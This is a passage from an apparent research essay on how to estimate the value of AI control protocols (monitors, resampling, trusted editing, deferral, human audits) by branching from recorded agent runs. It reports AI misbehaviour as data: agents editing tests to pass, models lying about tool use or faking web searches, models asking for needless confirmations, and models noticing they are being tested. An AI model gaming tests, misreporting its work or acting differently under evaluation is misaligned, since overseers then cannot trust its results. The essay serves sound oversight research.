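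This is the best evidence so far that a tester can estimate the value of a protocol without running it, but the check is not very strict. If the comparison without reviews also had 456 runs, each live gain could be off by about six points, so the check could easily miss smaller errors. The nine results are also not independent, because the estimates from randomized runs all use the same 2,280 runs.

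The method also produced useful estimates on two other benchmarks. On ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls related to time and calculations gained 1.8 points, but the effect is uncertain because the interval runs from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp gained 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But the researchers examined 49 groups, and two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. They recommend confirming such findings in a new experiment.

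The third test measured rule violations instead of completed tasks, so it is more relevant to safety. After a coding agent failed some tests, it received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests, chosen by coin flip. The harmful note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 after the fifth, when one attempt was left. The intervals overlap, so the apparent increase in the effect may be partly chance, but a developer could use results like these to decide when to monitor most closely.

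An intervention protocol's rule can be to respond whenever a monitor raises a flag. If the monitor reads only what the records contain, replaying them shows where it would have raised one. The developer with three monitors and ten thresholds could therefore score all 30 combinations on one set of randomized runs. Testing four responses would take four sets, or about 9,000 runs at the size of the retail experiment, instead of 120,000. The effect model would probably need each monitor's score as a feature, since a review may help more when the agent's action looks suspicious.

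A developer who has already chosen a monitor can limit randomization to the points it flags. Each run then has few random decisions, so the weights stay small and the developer may not need an effect model. The developer can also use these records to score a higher threshold, which selects some of the same flags, but not a lower one, because the system never responded at the additional points.

Every new response requires new runs. Records of GPT-6 Luna's reviews don't show how well another reviewer would do, or what would happen if a trusted model took over. A new agent also needs its own runs, since it may react differently to being corrected, as the two agents in the retail test did. Sawarni and colleagues note that both of those agents are relatively small. The runs also must not affect one another, as they might if several agents worked on the same code base.

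Randomizing is riskier when the outcome is serious harm, because the system deliberately ignores some flags. A developer can limit the risk by randomizing in a test environment, or by ignoring only a random 10% of flags and responding to the rest. With the 10% option, each ignored flag has a weight of ten, which makes the estimate less precise. Estimates are also less precise when harms are rare. If a response cuts the harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, a simple comparison of 1,140 runs with the response and 1,140 without would usually fail to distinguish the reduction from chance.

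## Which model calls must be live for each response?

A response changes the rest of a run, but a tester doesn't need a whole new run to find out how. A language model's output depends on the text it receives and on chance. If that text is already in the recording, the tester can make the call without an environment, store the result and reuse it. If the text includes something the response changed, such as a new tool result, the call must be live.

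The table applies this rule to each response. In every row, the tester can also store the monitor's scores for all recorded steps. The monitor must also run during every live continuation, because it may flag again.

| Response | Score from storage | Sample once and store | Run live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Whole run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stop for good | Run up to the flag | Nothing | Nothing, if the value of a stopped run is known |
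| Warning | Run up to the flag | Agent's first reply to the warning | Environment and agent |
| Resampling | Run up to the flag, or to the next one if the system carries out the recorded action | New proposals and their scores | Environment and agent, after a different action |
| Trusted editing | Same as resampling | First edit | Environment and agent, plus the editor at later flags |
| Defer for one step | Same as resampling | Trusted model's first action | Environment and agent, plus the trusted model at later flags |
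| Defer for the rest of the run | Run up to the flag | Trusted model's first action | Environment and trusted model |
| Incrimination | Run up to the first audit, or the whole run if there is none | Extra proposals and the decision to audit | Whatever follows a pause, a halt or a verdict |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that covers most of these rows. It can redraw an action (as in resampling), force a chosen action (trusted editing), change the model from some step onward (defer-to-trusted), or alter a tool's result (a warning added to the output). It then reruns everything after the changed step several times. The demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared results, so there is no real environment to rebuild.

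### Resampling, editing and handovers

When a protocol resamples without a warning, the agent receives the recorded prompt again, so a tester can draw new proposals once and reuse them. Suppose the tester draws ten at a flagged step and the monitor flags six of them. If the protocol allows three new attempts, the estimated chance that the monitor flags all three is one in six, because 20 of the 120 ways to choose three proposals from ten contain only flagged ones. With two attempts, it is 15 out of 45, or one in three. The tester could use the same ten proposals to find which action a rule like "take the least suspicious of five" selects. For 135 flagged runs, drawing and scoring the proposals takes 1,350 calls to the agent and 1,350 to the monitor, and needs no environment.

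The stored proposals don't show what happens after the system executes one. Some protocols compare the new proposals with the original and may keep the original, in which case the recording stays valid until the next flag. If the system instead executes a new proposal with the same command, the recording may not stay valid. Agents often write reasoning along with an action, and if that reasoning stays in the history, the agent's next input differs from the recorded one even though the environment is the same.

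If the system carries out a different action, the environment and every later agent call must be live. A tester who expects to compare many selection rules can run a live continuation from each stored proposal. If *Y*ⱼ is the average outcome after proposal *j*, the value of a rule at this step is

*V*(rule) = Σ P(rule selects proposal *j*) · *Y*ⱼ.

This works as long as the continuations contain no further flags. If a continuation contains another flag, the rule also determines what happens after it, and different rules need different continuations from that point.

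For trusted editing, the editor reads the recorded history and the flagged proposal, so the tester can store the editor's first edit. If the editor leaves the action unchanged, the recording again stays valid until the next flag. If the editor changes the action, the original agent has to continue live from the result, and the editor has to be available for later flags. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method for training robot agents, follows this pattern. It restores a simulator to an earlier state, executes an action proposed by a coach, and lets the original agent continue. It stores the original run and the new ones as a tree, in which several actions can branch from the same state. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version and reruns the later steps. Where it cannot execute those steps, it predicts their results, which takes fewer resources but brings back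 the problems of a simulated environment.

Defer-to-trusted needs live calls to both models if the original agent regains control after one step, and only to the trusted model if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of handover. Their ALFWorld planner kept control to the end, but on ScienceWorld the system carried out three actions from a known solution and then returned control to the agent. Those three actions needed no model calls, but a real trusted model would have to be called because it has no known solution to follow.

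A clean restart can take less compute to test than any of these, because stored attempts at the same task can stand in for the new one, as Jain and Vedam showed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used eight stored attempts at each coding task to find points in failed runs where starting over looked better than continuing. They estimated from the stored attempts that 45% of restarts would succeed, and 39% of 240 real restarts did. The difference could be chance, but the estimate was probably somewhat too high because the researchers had picked the points where the stored attempts made restarting look good. A tester who tries twenty resampling rules on one set of stored proposals and reports the best score will overestimate that rule's performance for the same reason. Choosing the rule on half of the samples and scoring it on the other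 half avoids this.

A restart that keeps some of the old work has to be live. Wang and colleagues gave the restarted agent the edits from the interrupted attempt, which they recovered by rerunning its recorded commands. They continued past the alarm to the agent's next edit, and then until it had stopped editing for a while, so that the restarted agent wouldn't receive an incomplete repair. A live system could do this only by letting the flagged agent keep working. That may be fine when the flag predicts a failed task, but not when it concerns a harmful action.

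### Incrimination and human auditors

The decision to audit is easy to score using stored proposals. A tester can draw ten extra proposals at each flag, save them, and try any rule on them, such as calling an audit if at least six look suspicious.

An audit's consequences are harder to predict because, as with any stop, the recording doesn't show what the user does next or what state the halt leaves behind. Even if the auditor clears the run, the recorded continuation applies only if nothing changed during the pause. A colleague might, for example, have added a branch to the server.

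The auditor may also be wrong. In the example of 1,000 recorded runs, the monitor missed 10 harmful runs and flagged 135 runs, 40 of them harmful. Suppose the extra proposals lead to an audit in 30 of those 40 and in 20 of the 95 harmless ones, with no more than one audit per run. If the auditor halts a share *e* of the harmful runs, and a halted run does no harm, then

harm rate = (10 + 10 + 30 · (1 − *e*)) / 1,000.

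A perfect auditor would reduce harm from 5.0% to 2.0%. Resampling reduced it to 3.0%, so the protocol would prevent more harm than resampling only if its auditor halted more than two thirds of the harmful runs that a perfect auditor would halt.

Little evidence exists on what *e* would be. Shen and colleagues gave one person with a software background 30 failed coding runs and 10 successful ones, in random order and without the outcomes, and asked for the first mistake in each. The annotator found a mistake in 23 of the failed runs and one of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, gave the same answer as the annotator in 15 of the 30 failed runs. The researchers also took ten of the steps the annotator had marked and reran the agent from just before and just after each one. At five of the ten, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before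 it.

If an auditor halted harmful runs as often as this person found mistakes, *e* would be 77% and the harm rate would be 2.7%. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If *e* were 13.6%, the harm rate would be 4.6%, hardly better than with no monitor. Neither task is quite the same as an audit, because finding an honest mistake in code differs from recognizing harmful behavior, and people clicking through prompts are less attentive than someone asked to investigate a single run.

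To get a measured value, a tester can show auditors each run up to the point where it was flagged, along with the extra proposals, as they would see them in practice, with harmless runs mixed in. The test should record the shares of harmful and harmless runs that the auditors halt, and how long each decision takes. The tester can store these verdicts and reuse them for other audit rules, but only if the workload stays similar. The testers in Anthropic's study rejected fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so a rule that calls three times as many audits may get worse verdicts on each. Review time is easy to overlook. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) found no study that measured an agent's costs, its reliability and the human effort around it together.

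Without such measurements, the tester has to assume an error rate and should report results for several. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 40% of their expert planner's actions with random ones, and their main conclusion held at all three levels. For the protocol above, the conclusion changes at *e* = 2/3, so a developer choosing between incrimination and resampling would need to know whether the auditors' error rate is above or below that.

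### Branching from the first flag

For responses that need a live continuation, the tester can keep the recorded part of each run and pay only for what follows:

1. Run the monitor on every recording and find the first flagged action. Keep the outcomes of the runs that have none.
2. For each flagged run, rebuild the environment as it was just before that action, and give the agent or trusted model the recorded history.
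3. Apply the response and let the run continue live to its end. Leave the monitor on, so that later flags trigger the response again.
4. Repeat step 3 *m* times with new random draws, and average the outcomes.
5. Do the same for each of the other responses, from the same starting points.

The protocol's value with a given response is then the average outcome over all recordings, using live outcomes for flagged runs and recorded outcomes for the rest.

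Suppose the 1,000 recorded runs have 20 steps each. Testing one response from scratch takes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 live steps. If an average of 12 steps remain after the first flag, branching once from each of the 135 flagged runs takes 135 × 12 = 1,620 live steps, and branching five times from each takes 8,100. Testing four responses takes 80,000 live steps from scratch, or 6,480 with one branch per flagged run.

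Generating one live ending for each flagged recording gives as precise a result as 1,000 new runs, provided that the agent hasn't changed and the rebuilt states are accurate. An unflagged recording is already a complete run under the protocol, and a flagged one becomes complete once it has a live ending.

Counting steps slightly overstates the saving, because late steps have longer prompts. If each step adds the same amount of text, the last 12 of 20 steps account for 83% of the text the agent reads in the whole run. Running one branch per flagged run would then require the agent to read 11% as much text as in 1,000 new runs, compared with the 8% estimated by counting steps.

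Shen and colleagues have published one of the most detailed procedures for rebuilding a run. They start a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's software environment, and execute the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compare the output, changed files and return code with the recording. They ignore differences such as timestamps but drop the run if anything else differs. Every few steps, they save an image of the container so that later continuations can start from the nearest image. The agent gets the recorded messages with nothing added, and only as many further steps as the original run had left. If the step count restarted, a continuation might finish a task that the original run would have had to abandon.

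Their study used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run because they branched from about 24 points in each to see how the chance of success changed over the whole run. A protocol test needs far fewer, since it needs branches from only one point in each flagged run unless a later comparison calls for more.

Executing the recorded commands requires no model calls. In the example, the tester executes 8 commands for each of the 135 flagged runs, or 1,080 in total. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids executing them by restoring the environment from a checkpoint and the agent's earlier outputs from a log. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and memory while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, and can start many copies from one saved state within milliseconds. Such systems matter most when a tool keeps a session open. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives chip-design software as an example.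 If the tester saves only the files, the tool must restart in every branch, which takes time and memory that a count of model calls doesn't include.

In *Planarian* (2026), an agent playing a video game can return to an earlier state after losing, and its next prompts then include information about the restored state. A tester who borrows a recovery system like this for a protocol test needs to account for that extra text, because it would be another intervention.

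### Comparing responses from the same starting points

Branching also makes two responses easier to compare. In the example, resampling completed 76.9% of all tasks and deferring 73.8%, a difference of 3.1 points. The unflagged runs contribute the same amount to both figures, so chance differences among them cancel out. The table shows how precisely different tests would measure this difference, assuming that every flagged run has the same chance of success under a given response.

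| Test | Live steps for both responses | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new runs per response | 40,000 | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 recordings, one branch per flagged run | 3,240 | ±1.6 points |
| 1,000 recordings, five branches per flagged run | 16,200 | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 recordings, one branch per flagged run | 16,200 | ±0.7 points |

New runs would usually fail to show which response completes more tasks, while single branches would usually show it with less than a tenth of the live steps. The last two rows use the same number of live steps, so a developer with plenty of recordings should branch once from more of them before branching repeatedly from the same ones. The advantage is greater when estimating one response's completion rate than when comparing responses. For deferring, the margin is ±2.7 points with one branch from each of the 135 flagged runs, ±2.5 with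 five branches from each, and ±1.2 with one branch from each of five times as many runs.

Repeated branches help even less when the outcome hardly varies. Shen and colleagues ran 150 coding tasks eight times each, and 77 succeeded every time while 28 failed every time. Zhang and colleagues repeated their branches five times from 72 points in each of two environments. The repeats changed which option was best at 4.2% of the points in one environment and 8.3% in the other, and barely affected the average results.

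Finding the best response for a single task takes many more attempts. Jain and Vedam looked for cases where stored attempts could establish whether to restart or continue. With five attempts per task and a correction for making 156 comparisons, even five failures in a row were still consistent with a success probability of up to 85%. None of the 103 comparisons with data gave a definite answer. This is less of a problem for a protocol test, because a protocol's average value doesn't depend on settling each case.

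Reusing stored branches also doesn't make them more informative. If a tester simulated a protocol a thousand times by picking at random from five stored endings, the results would look very precise but would still be based on only five endings. Shah's program draws new samples each time it estimates how responsibility divides among steps, because reusing stored values would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Shen and colleagues label each continuation with its run, step and random seed, never run the same one twice, and add new seeds when they need more data.

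To measure how much a response helps compared with doing nothing, a tester can use the recorded endings as the baseline if the recordings are an ordinary sample of runs. If the tester chose them because they ended badly, any response will look helpful, since some of the runs would have gone better on a second try anyway. Shen and colleagues tested restarts only on failed runs. Restarting raised success from 0% in the recordings to 39%, but the agent succeeded 26% of the time when it just continued again from the same points, so restarting added 13 percentage points.

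*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an extreme case. A run consists of four random choices, of which only the second and fourth affect the result, and the recorded run got the best possible score of 1. Redrawing the first choice and everything after it lowers the average score to 0.5, and so does redrawing the second choice and everything after it. Comparing these averages with the recorded score makes the first choice, which has no influence, seem to matter as much as the decisive second choice.

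The remedy is to run a control branch, as Gonuguntla did alongside every handover. In this branch of a protocol test, the system carries out the flagged action and the agent continues live.

Testers can reduce chance differences further by using the same random numbers in the branches they compare. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this reduces the samples needed to compare models on benchmark questions by up to 75%. It probably helps much less in a long run. Mahale shows that if the total variation distance between two branches' next-token probabilities is 0.18, the best possible method makes them choose the same token 82% of the time. If that held at every token, only 14% of pairs would still match after ten tokens. Simply giving both branches the same random number works far worse with a large vocabulary, and can bring agreement on a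 single token below 1%. The tester also needs control over the model's sampling, which providers of hosted models may not offer. Most of the benefit in a protocol test will therefore come from starting each response at the same point.

### Changing the threshold

If the developer decides that a harm is twice as bad as assumed, or that a handover costs more, they can reweight the stored outcomes without running new branches. Zhang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of costs on the same set of branches.

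Lowering the threshold requires new branches when it moves the first flag. Suppose the monitor gives the six actions in a recorded run the scores 3, 5, 2, 8, 4 and 9. If it flags scores of 8 or more, the first flag is at step 4, and the tester branches there. If the developer lowers the threshold to 5, the first flag moves to step 2. The stored branches then start too late, because in them the system has already carried out the action at step 2 without responding. Thresholds of 6 and 7 also put the first flag at step 4, and a threshold of 9 puts it at step 6, so the tester needs three starting points to cover every threshold from 5 to 9.

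Changing the threshold may make stored branches outdated even if the first flag stays at the same step. For example, if an action in a branch scored 6, the system let it through under the old threshold of 8 but would respond to it under a threshold of 5. The branch remains valid up to that action. A tester who saves the score of every live step can find such actions and branch again from there.

A higher threshold usually takes fewer live model calls to test. If a run no longer contains any flags, the tester can use its recorded ending. But in the six-step run, raising the threshold to 9 moves the first flag to step 6, so the tester needs a new branch from that step.

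If a lower threshold flags 200 of the 1,000 runs instead of 135, and the first flag comes earlier in 40 of the original 135, the tester needs 65 + 40 = 105 new starting points. At 12 steps each, one branch per response takes 1,260 live steps, plus any reruns where an old branch contains a newly flagged action.

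## How faithful is a run resumed from a recording?

In the example of 1,000 recorded runs, branching from the first flag took less than a tenth as many live steps as new runs would have. The saving is only useful if a resumed run behaves like one that nobody interrupted. The results will be wrong if the tester doesn't restore the environment exactly, if the history comes from another model or an older version of the agent, or if the agent notices that something is wrong. OpenAI has measured the size of such errors by resuming old conversations with new models and comparing the results with real use.

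### Forecasting a new model's behavior from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI has begun using to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers pick a random user message from a recent ChatGPT conversation, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as fabricating facts. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks the model's real replies to show how accurate the forecast was.

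The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

The method could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, on nine kinds of disallowed content across the three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as good as guessing.

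The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
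| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming the same rate for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and it did no better on the average score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore seems good at spotting large changes, but it can suggest changes that don't happen.

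Because the method regenerates a single turn, it measures what a model does next, not how a run ends. A model that lies about a tool may mislead the user, or the user may notice and still get the work done. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts only covered rates per reply. An intervention protocol's value depends on the final outcome, and the study provides no evidence on how accurately a resumed run reproduces that outcome.

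### Separating environment error from prefix error

To find out why some forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 in two ways. For the forecast, it continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. Later, it continued conversations that GPT-5.4 itself had begun in real use. In this second simulation, the history and the users' requests were the right ones. Apart from chance, any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's real rate must therefore come from the environment, meaning the software, settings and tools with which the researchers ran the model. The difference between the two simulations comes from the prefixes, since the model and the environment were the same in both. The two errors multiply:

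actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate with own prefixes) × (rate with own prefixes / forecast).

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation with the model's own prefixes gives 12, and the actual rate is 36. The prefix error is a factor of 1.2, the environment error is a factor of 3, and the total error is a factor of 3.6. The errors can also cancel. If the actual rate were 10, the forecast would be right even though the simulation with the model's own prefixes was too high.

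With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prefixes therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, which probably makes it more sensitive to such differences than most of the other behaviors.

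OpenAI had the model, the conversations and the tools, and still forecast one rate badly wrong. Nothing in the forecast would have revealed the error. OpenAI found the cause only because it also resumed a model's own conversations, much as Gonuguntla did with same-model controls.

### Simulated tools

An agent's environment is harder to restore than a chat. Some of a coding agent's tool calls go to external services, which may have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on the live services could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees.

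Their simulator could consult the original run, so that an identical tool call got an identical result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code base from the time of the session, search a database of past tool calls and results, and access network services in read-only mode.

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared history and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 resumed its own sessions with simulated tools, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

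This is a good result, but the judge only tested whether the continuations looked real. The researchers also tuned the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might find differences that this one missed. They also note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as it often will after a response such as defer-to-trusted.

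OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generated a new final turn. A Codex turn can contain many tool calls, so it is closer to a complete run than a chat reply is, but it still ends before the user answers. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. The judge chose Astra's simulated continuation over the real one 42.6% of the time. Comparing two models in the same simulation is safer than trusting either rate alone, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

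A language model simulating a tool can also give the right reply but get the environment's new state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the complete state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked each to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right on 99% to 100% of the 100 calls that changed nothing, but on only 10% to 23% of the 300 calls that changed something. When a call changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases.

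In the branch-deletion example, such a simulator might confirm that it had deleted twelve branches but keep several of them in its record. The agent would see nothing wrong until it next listed the branches, and a tester who counted deleted branches would get the wrong number. The test was strict because it required an exact match and included details such as timestamps that no model could predict. The models also answered without reasoning first. But they had the tool's code and the complete state, which a tester may not have for an outside service.

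Executing commands in a restored copy avoids this problem. When no copy exists, a tester can write the simulated tool as ordinary code and check it against the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. For each of 50 recorded interactions, the researchers worked out the state just before the tool call, loaded it into their simulator and compared its result with the real tool's. Because both tools start from the same state, any difference in the results comes from the tools themselves.

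There is less evidence on how simulated tools affect final outcomes. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model read the record of a run and judged whether the agent had completed its task. It recognized 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognized 87.5% of failures in both cases. If the agent's true success rate were 70%, simulated tools would lower the measured rate by about four percentage points.

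### Simulated users

A tester usually can't ask the original user to continue an old conversation either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than with people.

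On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Much of that index measures style, such as politeness. The gap in outcomes can be smaller. With GPT-4o as the user, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across difficulty levels, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. With GPT-5.1, the gap was 17.2 points. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also found that the agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Their simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

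These errors don't necessarily cancel when a tester compares two responses. A cautious trusted model may ask the user which branches to delete in more cases than the original agent would. A simulated user names them at once, but a real user might be away or answer "just the old ones". Deferring to the trusted model would then look better relative to resampling than it really is.

### A history written by another model

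With defer-to-trusted, the trusted model reads the first agent's history in both a live system and a branch, so it is realistic for the history to come from another model. Using another model's history causes error when a developer tests a new agent on recordings of an old one, because the new agent would have written a different history.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on nine models. Each model wrote the last reply in conversations it had begun itself and in conversations begun by each of the other eight, which gave 72 combinations of two different models. On questions about a passage of text, continuing from another model's history changed the score by up to about 4 points, and the change was statistically significant in 16 combinations. On an instruction-following test, the change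 ranged from −8 to +13 points and was significant in 18. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each test.

Using models from the same family did not reliably prevent the problem. Swapping one GPT-5 model for another made almost no difference on the passage questions. But GPT-5-nano did about 10 points better at following instructions when GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which also reflects how well the first model followed the earlier instructions.

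A model may also copy the behavior it finds in its history. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Llama model answered the same questions after different earlier exchanges. The model tended to repeat the earlier behavior. This effect was clear for refusals and for flattery of the user's opinions, but weak for made-up facts. Branches from a reckless old agent's recordings could therefore make a more careful new agent look more reckless than it would be in its own runs.

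Very old histories can still be useful for chat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent models continue public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had begun. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts made this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent ChatGPT conversations. But for six behaviors that mostly concern agents, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviors that includes all six, so I conclude only that the errors were much larger. Some of the error probably arises because users made different requests in the old conversations.

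### An agent that notices

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize text that somebody else has inserted into their replies. They first asked each model for its preference on harmless questions, such as indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text into the model's reply, written as if by the model, that argued for the opposite choice. They let the model continue, then asked it whether all of the text was its own.

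Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never labeled its own text as foreign. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its original preference 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across models, identifying an insertion was barely correlated with resisting it (0.08). Asking an agent whether it wrote its history is therefore a poor test of whether a foreign history affects its behavior.

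Small errors in reloading a run can also reveal to the model that something has changed. In one test on coding transcripts, the software that reloaded GPT-5.2's messages had added hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. The tags appeared only in the raw requests to the model, so a tester might never see them. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never commented on the alteration, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that a resumed run looks genuine.

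OpenAI's results are reassuring for chat and less so for agents. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or part of a test, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. But in the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models had written many of those sessions, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but that filter would miss any suspicions the models didn't write down.

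The same system card reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which language models simulated every tool. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

Some of these cues also occur in a live protocol. With trusted editing, for example, the agent's history contains an action the agent did not write, whether or not the run is a test. A tester should leave that cue in place and remove only the cues that come from rebuilding the run.

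### Checks to report

Four checks would let readers judge how far to trust results from branches:

1. Same-model control branches. The tester lets the flagged action go ahead and compares the endings with the recorded ones. In the example, the 135 flagged recordings contain 76 completed tasks, and branches with defer-to-trusted complete 54. If the control branches complete only 58, most of the apparent loss from deferring comes from resuming the run. With one control branch per recording, chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 completions. The tester should also compare how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test. If the recordings come from an older agent, the control should use that agent. A separate comparison of the new agent on old and new recordings then measures the prefix error.

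2. Agreement of the rebuilt state. The report should list what the tester compared, such as outputs, files and return codes, and how often they matched. It should also give the number of runs that the tester could not rebuild and the share of tool results that came from a simulator. Runs that use outside services are the hardest to rebuild and may be the ones where an agent can do the most damage. If 15 of the 135 flagged runs are missing, the overall harm and completion rates are each uncertain by up to 1.5 percentage points.

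3. Repeated branches. Running the same response five times from each of about 30 points shows how often the outcome changes by chance. Without this, a tester can't tell whether a single control branch that ends differently from its recording reveals an error in the rebuild or just ordinary variation.

4. A small set of full live runs. The tester runs the whole protocol from the start on a random sample of tasks and compares the results with the estimate from branches. This is the only check that can reveal an error the tester has not thought of, including a change in the agent's behavior before the first flag. With 200 runs, the completion rate has a margin of about six points either way, so the check will catch only large errors. If branches suggest a harm rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 2%, 200 live runs will contain about four harms, which is enough to expose the mistake. A behavior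 as rare as calculator hacking would probably escape notice. If it occurred in 35 of every 100,000 runs, there would be only a 7% chance of seeing it even once.
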